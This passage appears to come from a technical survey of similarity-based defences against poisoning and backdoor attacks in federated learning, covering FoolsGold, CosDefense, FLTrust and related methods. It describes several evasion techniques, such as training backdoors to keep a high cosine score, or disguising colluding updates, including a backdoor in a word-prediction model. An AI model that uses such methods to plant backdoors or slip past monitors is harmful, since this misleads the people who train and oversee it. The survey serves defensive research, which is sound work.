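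A server that can read the updates can make the correction with little extra computation, because it already computes u·ū, |u| and |ū| for the cosine. Sendros and colleagues suggested the correction but did not test it. In their system, each client gives a zero-knowledge proof that its score passed the threshold, revealing nothing else about the score. Using a separate average for each client would make these proofs much more complex.

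The same idea works with loss instead of direction. In *Beyond Non-IID* (2026), the server removes one client's update from the aggregate, measures the loss on a small dataset of its own and compares it with the loss of the full aggregate. If the loss rises, the update was helping. Unlike Zeno, which tests each update alone, this test measures what an update adds to the others. If the loss does not rise, the result is ambiguous, because removing a client that merely repeats what others sent has the same effect.

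Leaving one update out does little against collusion. If two clients send the same poisoned vector, each one's reference still contains the other's copy.

### A median or a majority vote

A server can make the reference harder for an attacker to move by using a robust average, such as the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value in each coordinate. For the nine clients that send (1, 2) and the one that sends (−59, −18), the median is (1, 2), and the attacker's cosine with it is −0.69. The server can also take a vote on signs. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) uses a vector that records whether more clients' updates would raise or lower each parameter. Each client gets one vote per parameter, however large its values are.

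A median limits self-inclusion bias but does not remove it. If ten updates are unrelated noise of length 1, each has a cosine of about 0.27 with their median and 0.32 with their average. Lengthening one update barely changes its cosine with the median but raises its cosine with the average towards 1.

Both references need an honest majority and represent only that majority, which matters when the data is text. Most parameters of the word-prediction model in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* belong to individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own data. If fewer than half the clients use a word, the median for its parameters is zero. A client's changes to those parameters then affect its similarity score only through the update's length, so a backdoor on a rare word can go undetected. In the same paper, accuracy without any attack was 16.2% when the updates were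 combined with a median and 19.3% when they were averaged. A server that uses the median only as a reference and averages the accepted updates avoids part of that loss, but honest clients with unusual data may still score badly.

### Other clients, pair by pair

The server can compare every update with every other instead of building one reference. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) scores each client by the average cosine similarity between its update and the other clients' updates. This is equivalent to rescaling all updates to length 1 and taking the inner product of the client's update with the average of the others. The score therefore avoids self-inclusion bias, and a long update counts no more than a short one.

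The number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, from 45 for 10 clients to 499,500 for 1,000. More seriously, honest updates may hardly resemble each other. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) found that the average cosine similarity between FedAvg clients' updates fell close to zero within a few rounds. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the backdoored update did not stand out in pairwise comparison because honest updates were also almost at right angles to each other. Privacy noise makes pairwise comparison harder still because it affects both vectors in each pair.

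If honest clients rarely agree closely, two clients that do look suspicious, which is the idea behind FoolsGold.

### FoolsGold: similarity as a sign of copies

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, consider an attacker who can register any number of clients. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding a different digit. Adding one malicious client with 1s labelled as 7s made the final model misread 35.9% of the 1s as 7s. Adding two raised this to 96.2%, because they outnumbered the only honest client that had 1s.

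FoolsGold assumes that honest clients have different data and therefore send different updates, while clients run by one attacker share a goal and keep pushing in the same direction. It gives client i a weight α_i as follows:

1. The server adds up all the updates that client i has sent so far. A single update depends on a random batch of data, and the sum smooths this out.
2. It computes the cosine c_ij between the sums of every two clients. Parameters of the output layer that matter more to the model's predictions count for more.
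3. It finds v_i, the highest cosine that client i has with any other client.
4. Where client j has a higher maximum than client i, it multiplies c_ij by v_i / v_j. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning. It protects an honest client that happens to resemble one of the copies.
5. It sets α_i to 1 minus the highest remaining cosine of client i, and divides all weights by the largest one.
6. It replaces α_i with κ · (ln(α_i / (1 − α_i)) + 0.5), cut off at 0 and 1, where κ is a constant. With κ = 1, any weight below 0.38 becomes 0 and any above 0.62 becomes 1.

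Suppose A and B are copies with a cosine of 0.95. An honest client C has cosines of 0.6 with A and 0.5 with B. Another honest client, D, has a cosine of 0.1 with A and 0 with B and C. Without pardoning, C would get a weight of 0.28. Pardoning reduces C's cosine with A to 0.38, so C keeps its full weight. D also keeps its full weight, and A and B get a weight of 0.

The server needs neither clean data nor an estimate of the number of attackers, and more copies make the pattern clearer. In one test, FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 malicious clients when only 10 clients were honest. In another, with five malicious clients, Fung and colleagues varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete, and the attack succeeded on less than 1% of its targets throughout. They ran most of these tests without the history or the weighting of parameters, and checked those parts separately.

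FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, which has no copies and so resembles no other client. Suppose ten honest clients have cosines of 0.7 with each other and a single attacker has a cosine of 0 with all of them. Step 5 gives each honest client 0.3 and the attacker 1. Step 6 reduces 0.3 to 0, so the attacker alone determines the next model. The reported experiments mostly gave each class to a single honest client, which makes honest updates less similar than in this example. Fung and colleagues recommend running FoolsGold together with MultiKrum configured for one attacker. In their test, the combination stopped a lone attacker and five copies at the same time, which neither method did alone.

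An attacker who knows the method can also disguise the copies. Two clients can add a random vector ζ to one poisoned update and subtract it from the other, which makes the updates look different but leaves their sum unchanged. This attack succeeded when FoolsGold compared all parameters, but failed when it compared fewer than the most important 10%. At 1%, however, honest clients also began to look like copies. An attacker can also wait and send poison only when the similarity between its clients is low enough. At a very strict limit of 0.01, this required at least ten malicious clients for every honest client that opposed them, which is demanding but possible for someone who can create accounts freely.

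FoolsGold did less well in later tests. Xu and colleagues ran it with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, on evenly distributed CIFAR-10 images. It stopped one backdoor attack almost completely, but against BadNets, a simple trigger attack, it did no better than plain averaging. The malicious clients had poisoned only 30% or 50% of their data, so much of each update served the ordinary task. When the server sampled 20 of 100 clients per round, the BadNets backdoor worked on 99.99% of the test images. This may be partly because sampling gives the server less history per client and fewer similar malicious updates to compare each round.

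FoolsGold also stores a summed update for every client. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes this memory use and the quadratic number of comparisons as an obstacle to scaling. In FoolsGold's original tests, the computation took less than 1.5 seconds with 50 clients.

### The client's own past

A server that keeps records can also compare a client with its own past, as FLDetector does. The prediction starts from the client's last gradient g, computed at the model w_old. For a smooth loss, the gradient at the new model w_new is approximately

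g + H · (w_new − w_old)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. The server estimates H from earlier rounds. In the implementation described by *FedSECA* (2024), the distance between the predicted and the actual update, averaged over ten rounds, is the client's suspicion score. If the scores form more than one cluster, the server splits the clients into two groups and keeps the less suspicious one.

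This comparison does not require honest clients to resemble each other, which should help with heterogeneous data. FLDetector still often fails on such data, possibly because it uses the same estimate of H for every client, although clients with different data have different losses. *FedRecover* (2022) tried a shared estimate to repair a model after an attack, and the resulting accuracy was sometimes close to random guessing. Consistency is also weak evidence of honesty, because a client that trains on the same flipped labels from the first round may be about as predictable as an honest one.

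*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) keeps both a short and a long history of each client's gradients. It uses them partly to distinguish malicious clients from unreliable ones, whose data are poor but still useful, and reports an accuracy loss of about 1% with up to 47.5% of clients malicious. All these methods need clients that participate repeatedly. If a server samples a few hundred phones out of millions each round, most will take part once or never, and the attacker can register new ones.

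### The current global model

The last candidate is the current model w. The server already has it, it requires no history, and no update in the current round affects it. But w is a position and does not indicate which way training should go. A positive cosine between u and w only means that u tends to make the parameters larger overall, and a negative cosine means that u tends to shrink them. Neither sign is good in itself, so the server has to look for clients whose cosine is unusual.

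CosDefense, by Yaldiz and colleagues, treats a high cosine similarity between w and a client's update as suspicious. The server computes the similarity using only the model's last layer, which is the most sensitive to the mix of labels in a client's data. It takes the absolute value of each similarity, rescales these scores so that they run from 0 to 1, and rejects every client whose score is at or above the mean. The rescaling doesn't affect which clients are rejected, because the mean is rescaled along with the scores. At least one score is always at or above the mean, so CosDefense rejects at least one client in every round, even without an attack.

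Yaldiz and colleagues tested it with 100 clients, of which the server sampled 10 per round. From round 200, 30% of the clients used inner product manipulation, sending negative multiples of the honest average. After 1,000 rounds the accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | No defence | Krum | Clipping and median | CosDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.8% | 9.8% | 19.3% | 83.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 10% | 21.2% | 67.6% |
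| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 20.9% | 52.0% |

These differences are large, even though Krum received the true number of attackers in each round. Yaldiz and colleagues explain that the malicious updates align with the model's parameters and so hold the model in place. Averaging may also contribute. If honest updates share a small component along w and are otherwise unrelated, averaging preserves that component while much of the rest cancels, so the average has a larger cosine with w than a typical honest update does. An attacker who sends the negative of that average has an equally large cosine with the opposite sign, and CosDefense ignores the sign. If this is right, the score is very good at detecting this particular attack, which is the only one in the paper's experiments.

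Xu and colleagues use the cosine between w and the whole update, and reject clients whose cosine is more than one standard deviation above or below the median. This test alone cut a backdoor's success rate to 3.8% with evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, but the backdoor still worked 77.6% of the time with heterogeneous data. Their full method, AlignIns, also compares signs and clips the accepted updates, which brought the rate down to 1.7%.

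Five years before CosDefense, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* had shown how to evade a related check, in which the server compares each client's complete local model with w. An attacker's enlarged update stands out on that score. The attacker can avoid this by training on a combined loss:

α · (loss on the ordinary and backdoor data) + (1 − α) · (1 − cos(local model, w))

The second term rewards the attacker's update for looking normal. In a test where the attacker wanted the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", training with this term kept the cosine similarity high and planted the backdoor more effectively than only scaling the update to an inconspicuous length.

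The result does not carry over directly to CosDefense, where an attacker needs a low cosine in the last layer, which is easier to arrange. Every sampled client receives w, so an attacker can calculate its own cosine before sending its update. It cannot do this when the reference depends on the server's data or on other clients' updates. The attacker can then subtract the part of its last-layer update that lies along w. If the cosine was 0.2, the last-layer update keeps 98% of its length and its score drops to zero, the lowest possible.

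## How similar honest updates are, and scoring by layer or sign

Whatever the reference vector, a score can separate clients only if honest updates resemble it more than poisoned ones do, and the difference is large compared with the variation among scores. Separation is the mean honest score minus the mean poisoned score, divided by the standard deviation of scores within each group. Suppose honest cosines average 0.3 and poisoned ones 0.1, both are normally distributed, and the server sets its threshold at 0.2. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.05, the separation is 4 and the server misclassifies about 2% of clients. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the separation is 1 and the server misclassifies 31%.

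### What makes honest updates differ

An honest update is the sum of a part g that all honest clients share and a part e that is the client's own:

u = g + e

If the individual parts have equal lengths and are at right angles to g and to each other, then

cos(u, g) = |g| / √(|g|² + |e|²)

cos(u_i, u_j) = |g|² / (|g|² + |e|²)

The cosine between two honest updates is the square of the cosine between an honest update and the shared direction. If e is three times as long as g, an honest update has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared direction but only 0.10 with another honest update. A server that compares clients with each other therefore gives honest updates much lower scores than a server that compares them with a good reference.

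Small batches make e longer. A random batch of 64 images from ten classes contains 6.4 cat images on average, but one client's batch can easily have four and another's nine, and the second client's gradient pushes the model harder towards predicting "cat". Using four times as many examples halves this sampling error, which raises the cosine with g from 0.32 to 0.55 in the example.

Taking more local steps has a similar effect. If the gradient changes little during local training, the shared parts of T steps add up to T · |g|, while the independent sampling errors partly cancel and add up to √T · |e|. After 50 steps, the length of the accumulated error relative to the accumulated shared part falls from 3 to 0.42, and the pairwise cosine rises from 0.10 to 0.85.

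Heterogeneous data adds a difference between clients that does not cancel over local steps. A client with mostly cat pictures pushes the model the same way at every step, so this part of e grows as fast as the shared part, g. If this part is twice as long as g, the pairwise cosine cannot exceed 0.20, however many local steps the clients take.

Finally, honest scores tend to fall late in training, because g shrinks and the sampling error may not.

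### Honest cosines in FedSGD and FedAvg

Li and colleagues computed the cosine between every pair of updates from honest clients, with no attack. FedSGD clients used a single batch, and FedAvg clients took 50 local steps. They tested both with identically distributed data and with a strongly heterogeneous split in which every client had no examples of some classes.

The FedSGD cosines varied widely and many were negative, even when all clients had the same data distribution. FedAvg updates on identically distributed data were the most similar, pointing in almost the same direction, and heterogeneous data made them less similar. The paper plots these cosines without giving averages, so the comparison is only qualitative, but it fits the arithmetic above. On CIFAR-10, each client had 2,500 images. A FedSGD update used 64 of them, while 50 local steps of FedAvg processed 3,200, more than one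 pass over the client's data.

Attackers can hide small changes within the normal variation among honest updates. In the same study, 5 of 20 clients attacked using the small coordinated shifts of *A Little Is Enough*, on identically distributed CIFAR-10 data. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell from 82% to 10% with FedSGD, but only from 80% to 78% with FedAvg. Larger FedSGD batches helped several defences. But even when each client computed every gradient on all 2,500 of its images, only ClippedClustering, which groups clients by the pairwise cosine similarity of their updates, reached acceptable accuracy.

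ClippedClustering depends on honest clients being similar. With FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a sign-reversal attack lowered its accuracy from 79.7% to 78.0% when the data was identically distributed across clients, and from 62.5% to 24.3% when it was heterogeneous.

Li and colleagues also designed an attack that exploits the variation. The attacker, who knows all honest updates, splits them into two clusters as the server would and calculates the average cosine δ between the clusters. It then points the poisoned update as far from the honest average as possible while keeping its cosine with the centre of the larger cluster just above δ. If that centre lies 10 degrees from the honest average, the attacker can deviate by 36 degrees when δ is 0.9 and by 100 degrees when δ is 0. In the second case, the poisoned update has a negative cosine with the honest average and still joins the larger cluster. In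 tests, FedSGD models trained on heterogeneous data diverged when 15% of clients were malicious. FedAvg on identically distributed MNIST digits converged at every share of attackers tested.

### The argument that similarity fails late in training

*Secure-CHG* makes the stronger claim that similarity scores stop working altogether as the model converges, because poisoned updates can then pass for noise in honest ones. This argument assumes that all updates shrink towards zero, that honest updates become random vectors with mean zero, and that attackers keep their updates about as short as honest ones.

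The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but each of them is doubtful in practice. With heterogeneous data, training can settle at a point where the clients' gradients cancel even though none of them is small. Honest updates are then neither small nor random. An attacker who sends random vectors with mean zero does little lasting damage, because planting a backdoor requires updates in a consistent direction. A hundred updates of length 0.1 in one direction sum to a vector of length 10, while a hundred in random directions sum to one of length about 1, so a server that sums each client's updates over time could still detect the difference.

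The argument also puts the chance of a negative cosine at about one half for honest and malicious clients alike, which is wrong for the paper's filter. The filter compares each update with an average that includes it, and this self-inclusion bias gives each of ten unrelated updates of equal length a cosine of about 0.32. The filter would therefore accept nearly every client instead of rejecting half. It would still be useless, but nearly all its mistakes would be accepting malicious updates.

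The paper measures how often attacks succeed. Ten clients trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, and two of them labelled dogs as cats. Averaged over rounds 21 to 50, the attack succeeded 47.1% of the time without a defence, 42.0% with MultiKrum and 50.8% with FLTrust. MultiKrum had protected the model for about the first 20 rounds. This pattern is consistent with the argument, but it would also appear if a little poison got through in every round and accumulated. Measurements of update lengths and cosines could distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports neither. It does include a two-dimensional plot in which malicious updates are separate from honest ones in round 5 and overlap with them in round 45. The plotting method, t-SNE, preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the overlap is only weak evidence about the full vectors.

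The proposed remedy adds a second kind of information. Each client reports its "hardness" h, the loss on its own training data, and the server multiplies the client's last-layer gradient by it to get a vector x. For any group S of clients, the server calculates

U(S) = |a|² − |x_S − a|²

where x_S is the group's average of x and a is the average over all clients. A client's contribution is its Shapley value, the average amount by which it raises U when it joins a group. The idea is that clients with flipped labels still have a high loss when honest clients' losses are close to zero.

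With this score and two filters for the early rounds, the attack succeeded 18.8% of the time. Without the filters it succeeded 67.3% of the time, more often than with no defence. Multiplying by the loss may be partly responsible, since it lengthens malicious clients' vectors and so gives them more influence on a. For example, if eight honest clients each have a loss of 0.5, two malicious clients each have a loss of 2, and all the gradients are the same length, the two groups have equal total weight in a.

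The remedy has other drawbacks. Clients report their own hardness, so a malicious client can report a low value. An honest client with unusual data may have a high value, which *Secure-CHG* names as a problem for future work. One of the early filters rejects every client whose trust score is in the lowest quarter, even if no client is malicious. The benefit also varied by dataset. On medical images, the attack succeeded 8.9% of the time with the full method and 9.5% without any defence.

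### Why unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles

Two unrelated vectors with d coordinates typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, positive or negative. If we rotate the coordinates so that one vector points along the first axis, and scale the other to length 1, the cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1. If all directions are equally likely, each square averages 1/d, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. This is about 0.005 for a model with 44,000 parameters and 0.0008 for one with 1.6 million.

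Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, argue that cosine similarity may fail to identify honest clients in large models because it tends to zero in high dimensions. This is true of unrelated vectors, but honest updates are related as long as they share a part g. With 1.6 million parameters, an honest cosine of 0.05 is about 60 times the typical cosine of two random vectors. High dimension therefore makes random noise easier to recognise, if the server sets its threshold low enough.

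The calculation assumes noise spread evenly over all directions, which gradient noise is not. Evenly spread noise in a model with 100,000 parameters would keep nearly all pairwise cosines within 0.01 of their mean, but the FedSGD cosines in Li and colleagues' study varied widely. Honest gradients must therefore differ mostly along a small number of directions, possibly those that make one class more likely than another. If λ_k is the variance of the noise along direction k, the number of dimensions that matters is

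d_eff = (Σ λ_k)² / Σ λ_k²

and two unrelated noise vectors have a typical cosine of 1/√d_eff. Noise concentrated evenly in 25 directions gives 0.2, even in a model with a million parameters. An honest cosine of 0.05 would then be indistinguishable from noise.

A separate problem of large models is that one score can hide a change confined to a few parameters. The whole-model cosine is a weighted sum of the cosines in the layers:

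cos(r, u) = Σ_ℓ (|r_ℓ| · |u_ℓ|) / (|r| · |u|) · cos(r_ℓ, u_ℓ)

where r_ℓ and u_ℓ are the parts of the vectors in layer ℓ. Layers with long updates dominate the sum. Suppose an honest update has length 1 and its last-layer part has length 0.1. An attacker adds a vector of length 0.2 to the last layer, at right angles to what is there. The poisoned update still has a cosine of 0.98 with the honest one. Within the last layer, the cosine is 0.45.

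### Scoring each layer separately

Scoring layers separately prevents the largest ones from hiding changes in the others. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) uses a network whose first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and whose first convolutional layer has about 600. If the server applies Krum to the whole model, the dense layer almost entirely determines which update Krum selects.

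Their method, Layerwise Cosine Aggregation, first clips long updates to the median norm. It then applies an existing rule F to each layer, with cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance, and joins the results:

LF(u_1, …, u_n) = (F(u_1,1, …, u_n,1), …, F(u_1,k, …, u_n,k))

Here u_i,ℓ is the part of client i's update in layer ℓ, and k is the number of layers. If F is Krum, the server selects one client's update separately for each layer, so the next model can combine one client's first layer with another's last layer.

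The paper claims a better guarantee on the angle between Krum's output and the true gradient because a layer has fewer parameters than the model, but it doesn't account for the layer's gradient also being shorter. Suppose two layers have gradients of length 1 and 0.2, and Krum's average output is within 0.2 and 0.3 of the true gradient, respectively. In the second layer, the error can exceed the gradient, so there is no guarantee on the output's direction. The worst layer's angle bound is never better than the whole model's. However, the layers' bounds on the inner product add up to a bound at least as good as the whole model's, here 0.78 against 0.67. Scoring by layer can therefore improve the guarantee for the whole step even when one layer has no guarantee on its direction.

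The justification for switching to cosine distance is also incomplete. The two distances rank updates identically when all norms are equal, but clipping to the median norm still leaves about half of the updates shorter than the rest.

The experiments tested three rules, each in its original form, applied by layer, with cosine distance and clipping, and with all these changes combined. Malicious clients trained on random labels, an attack often combined with enlarged updates. The table gives average accuracy over the last ten rounds. CelebA-S is a smile-detection task in which each client holds the pictures of one celebrity, so the data are heterogeneous.

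| Rule and dataset | Original | By layer | Cosine and clipping | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, CIFAR-10 | 83.6% | 86.0% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| Krum, CelebA-S | 72.3% | 84.1% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| GeoMed, CelebA-S | 87.6% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 89.7% |
| Bulyan, CIFAR-10 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Bulyan, CelebA-S | 82.9% | 75.7% | 90.4% | 89.9% |

In these tests, GeoMed picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. The tested version of Bulyan averages the five updates with the best Krum scores, which makes it the same as MultiKrum with m = 5.

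The combined method beat the original rule in all five rows, but scoring by layer was not always the reason. On CelebA-S, scoring by layer alone lowered the accuracy of GeoMed and Bulyan by about 7 points, and Bulyan did slightly better with only cosine distance and clipping. The gains are also weak evidence that the method catches attackers. Krum's accuracy on CelebA-S rose by 16 points under attack, and it rose by the same amount with no attacker present, from 72.4% to 88.5%. The method seems mainly to choose more useful honest updates, which is valuable because Krum's loss of accuracy is a common reason not to use it.

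García-Márquez and colleagues do not report how often the method accepts malicious clients or rejects honest ones. Making more decisions per round gives the method more chances to err. For example, if a malicious client has an independent 5% chance of being chosen in each of ten layers, it has a 40% chance of supplying at least one.

### Comparing signs

The server can also discard the sizes of the coordinates and compare only their signs. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MUDGUARD*, do this in a method for cases where most clients may be malicious. They start from the adjusted cosine, which subtracts the mean update ū before comparing two clients:

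A_ij = (u_i − ū)·(u_j − ū) / (|u_i − ū| · |u_j − ū|)

Subtracting the mean makes the adjusted cosine depend on the lengths of the updates. The updates (1, 0) and (3, 0) have an ordinary cosine of 1. If these are the only two clients' updates, their mean is (2, 0), their differences from it are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and their adjusted cosine is −1. If the honest updates form one tight group and the poisoned updates form another, the adjusted cosine is close to 1 within each group and close to −1 between them, whichever group is larger.

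The server then describes each client by its row of A and calculates the Euclidean distance between every two rows. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm groups clients that have enough neighbours within a distance α and leaves out isolated ones. Wang and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed updates, an α below √2 keeps malicious clients out of honest clusters, and they use α = 1. The proof does not guarantee that honest clients stay together, so an honest client with unusual data may be left out.

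In the complete system, clients send only signs, because this makes the calculation much cheaper on encrypted updates. If p of the d signs differ between two updates, their cosine is

1 − 2p/d

All sign vectors have the same length, so nobody gains by scaling up an update. But a parameter with a tiny, mostly random gradient counts as much as one with a large gradient. Comparing only signs also makes it easier to hide a change in a few parameters, because reversing 1% of the signs lowers the score by at most 0.02, however important those parameters are.

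The main detection test had 100 clients, 60 of them malicious, with moderately heterogeneous data. The table compares three ways of clustering on MNIST. FLAME clusters updates by ordinary cosine similarity. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the true negative rate. An honest client grouped with malicious ones counts as a false positive.

| Attack | FLAME | Adjusted cosine, full values | Signs, with privacy noise |
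|---|---|---|---|
| Random updates | 0.82 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Label flipping | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Backdoor with a trigger | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| Edge-case backdoor | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 0.88 |

Both versions of MUDGUARD did much better than FLAME, although FLAME assumes an honest majority, which the test did not have. Under label flipping, using only signs raised the share of honest clients grouped with malicious ones from about 1% to 8%. Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to the missing magnitudes. But only the sign version included noise for differential privacy, so the table does not separate the effect of the noise from that of the missing magnitudes. The edge-case backdoor was the hardest attack to detect. It uses unusual images that closely resemble the attacker's target class, so the poisoned updates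 point in nearly the same direction as honest ones.

MUDGUARD's server averages each cluster separately and returns the result only to that cluster's members, without deciding which cluster is malicious. An honest client wrongly placed in a malicious cluster (a false positive) therefore receives a poisoned model. Honest clients that fall into different clusters lose the benefit of each other's data.

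Most grouping errors came early, before the malicious models had fitted their poisoned data, and detection rates approached 100% after the model converged. *Secure-CHG* predicts the opposite. Wang and colleagues agree that ordinary cosines become unreliable at convergence, because honest updates then point in different directions. However, their attackers were a majority and did not shrink their updates to imitate honest noise. Whether detection gets harder or easier late in training therefore seems to depend on the attack and the score, as well as on how far the model has converged.

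### Comparing each coordinate with the reference

H+ replaces the cosine with an average of coordinate-wise ratios:

H(r, u) = (1/d) · Σ |r_i| / (|u_i − r_i| + |r_i|)

Each coordinate contributes 1 if it equals the reference, 1/2 if it is zero or twice the reference, 1/3 if it has the opposite sign and the same size, and 1/10 if it is ten times the reference. Like sign comparison, H limits the influence of any single coordinate, but it also responds to size. Both are weak against changes concentrated in a few coordinates, since altering 1% of the coordinates can lower H by at most 0.01.

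A client that sends only zeros scores 0.5. An honest client scores less than that if its noise is larger than the reference in most coordinates, because each of those coordinates then contributes less than 1/2. Noisy honest clients could therefore rank below clients that contribute nothing. H+ also subtracts a penalty for unusual length:

score = H(r, u) − ρ · max(|u|, τ/|u|)

The penalty is smallest when |u| = √τ and grows for both longer and shorter updates. The server has to choose ρ and τ, and a τ that suits the long updates of early training may penalise honest clients later, when their updates are shorter. H+ computes the score on several random segments of the parameters and accepts only clients that rank among the best on every segment.

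When no clean data is available, H+ takes its reference from an existing robust rule, such as the median, and then averages the accepted updates. In one test, 20% of the clients sent Gaussian noise. On moderately heterogeneous CIFAR-100 data, the best accuracies during training were 49.0% with the median alone and 55.1% with H+. With stronger heterogeneity, they were 22.8% and 54.2%. On moderately heterogeneous CIFAR-10, H+ was slightly less accurate than the median, at 68.0% against 68.3%.

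Averaging probably accounts for much of the large gains. A median discards a lot of information when clients differ, and any filter that removed the noisy clients and averaged the rest would recover it. Gaussian noise is also among the easiest attacks to detect. To show that the ratio itself helps, Zuo and colleagues would have to compare it with the cosine using the same reference, segments and selection rule.

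### Combining several measures

Because each measure misses some attacks, a server can use several at once. AlignIns, for example, accepts an update only if it passes both a cosine test and a sign test. If two tests each caught 60% of malicious clients independently, together they would catch 84%.

False positives add up in the same way. If honest scores are normally distributed, AlignIns's limit of one standard deviation on the cosine excludes 32% of honest clients when there is no attack. A second, independent test with equally strict limits would raise this to 53%. With limits at two standard deviations, one test would reject 4.6% and two would reject 8.9%, but more attackers would pass. In practice the tests overlap, because an honest client with unusual data tends to stand out on several measures. A second test therefore catches fewer additional attackers, and rejects fewer additional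 honest clients, than these figures suggest.

Alternatively, the server can merge the measures into one score. A simple sum requires a weight for each, and a measure with a large range may dominate. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure, takes both the ranges and the correlations from the data:

D² = (s − m)ᵀ · C⁻¹ · (s − m)

Here s lists a client's scores on all measures, m is the average of these lists, and C is their covariance matrix. Suppose two measures have a correlation of 0.9 among honest clients. A client one standard deviation above average on both has D = 1.0, which is ordinary. A client one standard deviation above average on one and one below on the other has D = 4.5, because that combination is rare even though neither score is unusual by itself.

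This distance needs no hand-chosen weights, but the server has to estimate C from the same clients it is judging. A large group of attackers changes m and C, which makes the group look less unusual. The estimate is also poor when few clients take part. With four measures, C has ten distinct entries, and a round with ten clients provides only ten observations for estimating them.

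## Turning scores into weights

To protect the model, the server needs a rule that turns each similarity score into a weight. Hard selection gives each update a weight of 0 or 1, while graded weighting gives it a weight that rises with its score. Suppose the server sees four updates without privacy noise, and their cosines with the reference vector are 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and −0.8. Most rules accept the updates at 0.9 and 0.6 and reject the one at −0.8. They differ on the update at 0.1, which may come from a careful attacker or from an honest client with unusual data.

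### Thresholds and top-k selection

The simplest rule accepts every update that scores above a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, the server has to know what honest clients usually score, and those scores change during training. Suppose honest cosines are normally distributed with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 then rejects 16% of honest clients. If the mean later falls to 0.1, the same threshold rejects 84%. A lower threshold keeps more honest clients but also admits more poisoned updates. An attacker who can estimate its own score can get the full weight of an honest client by scoring just above the threshold.

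Top-k selection accepts the k updates with the highest scores. It uses only the ranking, so it doesn't fail when all scores fall together, but the server has to know how many clients are malicious to choose k. If it keeps 80 of 100 clients and 40 are malicious, it accepts at least 20 malicious updates even when every honest client scores higher than every malicious one. If no clients are malicious, it drops 20 honest clients every round, and they tend to be the same ones.

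Sampling makes k harder to choose. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and the server samples ten clients per round and keeps eight of their updates. In 32% of rounds, more than two of the ten are malicious, so the server keeps at least one poisoned update. In 36% of rounds, fewer than two are malicious, so the server drops at least one honest update unnecessarily.

The trimmed mean works similarly on each parameter separately. The server drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest, with k at least as large as the number of malicious clients. That number is hard to know, though this is often not apparent from experiments. Cao and colleagues, for instance, gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of attackers when comparing them with FLTrust.

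### Clustering

With clustering, the server looks for a gap between groups of updates, so it needs no threshold on the score. A common version uses the K-means algorithm to split the updates into two groups and keeps the larger one. The split always produces two groups, so the server discards honest updates even when there is no attack. If most clients are malicious, the server keeps the wrong group.

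DBSCAN, the algorithm in MUDGUARD, doesn't fix the number of groups in advance, but the server has to choose the radius within which it looks for neighbours. If the radius is too small, honest clients with unusual data look isolated. If it is too large, poisoned updates join the honest group. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, set the radius with the help of a few clients that the server already knows to be honest:

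1. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients and takes a fairly small one as the radius.
3. It runs DBSCAN and keeps the cluster that contains the two honest clients whose distance set the radius. If they are isolated, it normally keeps the cluster nearest to them. Members more than three radii from every known honest client are dropped.
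4. It gives isolated updates a second chance. A small neural network generates artificial points near the edge of the honest cluster, and DBSCAN runs again. An isolated update joins the cluster if these points connect the two.
5. It takes the plain average of the original updates in the final cluster.

In the main image test, 20 clients trained on CIFAR-10, and malicious clients could choose each round whether to attack. When 10% of clients were malicious and used the small coordinated shifts of *A Little Is Enough*, accuracy was 37.1% with plain averaging, 39.5% with DPFLA (which keeps the larger of two K-means groups), and 81.0% with EnCAgg. When 60% were malicious, accuracy was 17.1% with DPFLA and 80.7% with EnCAgg.

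The known honest clients probably account for much of this result. None of the seven rival methods averaged only those clients' updates, so the experiments don't show how much the clustering adds. The artificial points seem to matter little. Removing them lowered performance by about 0.1 points in a news-recommendation test with 10% malicious clients, while removing the projection lowered it by about 0.7.

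Because of the projection, the clustering also misses any change at right angles to both directions. Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who exploits this and knows the aggregation rule and the honest updates. With 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg still reached 94.7% accuracy, against 73.1% for plain averaging. The test was probably on MNIST, since no CIFAR-10 accuracy in the paper exceeds about 82%.

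### FLTrust: the cosine as a weight

FLTrust uses the cosine itself as the weight, so the server needs no threshold, only its small clean dataset. In each round:

1. The server trains the current model on its own dataset, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate as the clients. The resulting change is the reference vector r.
2. It gives client i the trust weight t_i = max(0, cos(r, u_i)), which excludes every update that points away from r.
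3. It rescales each update to the length of r.
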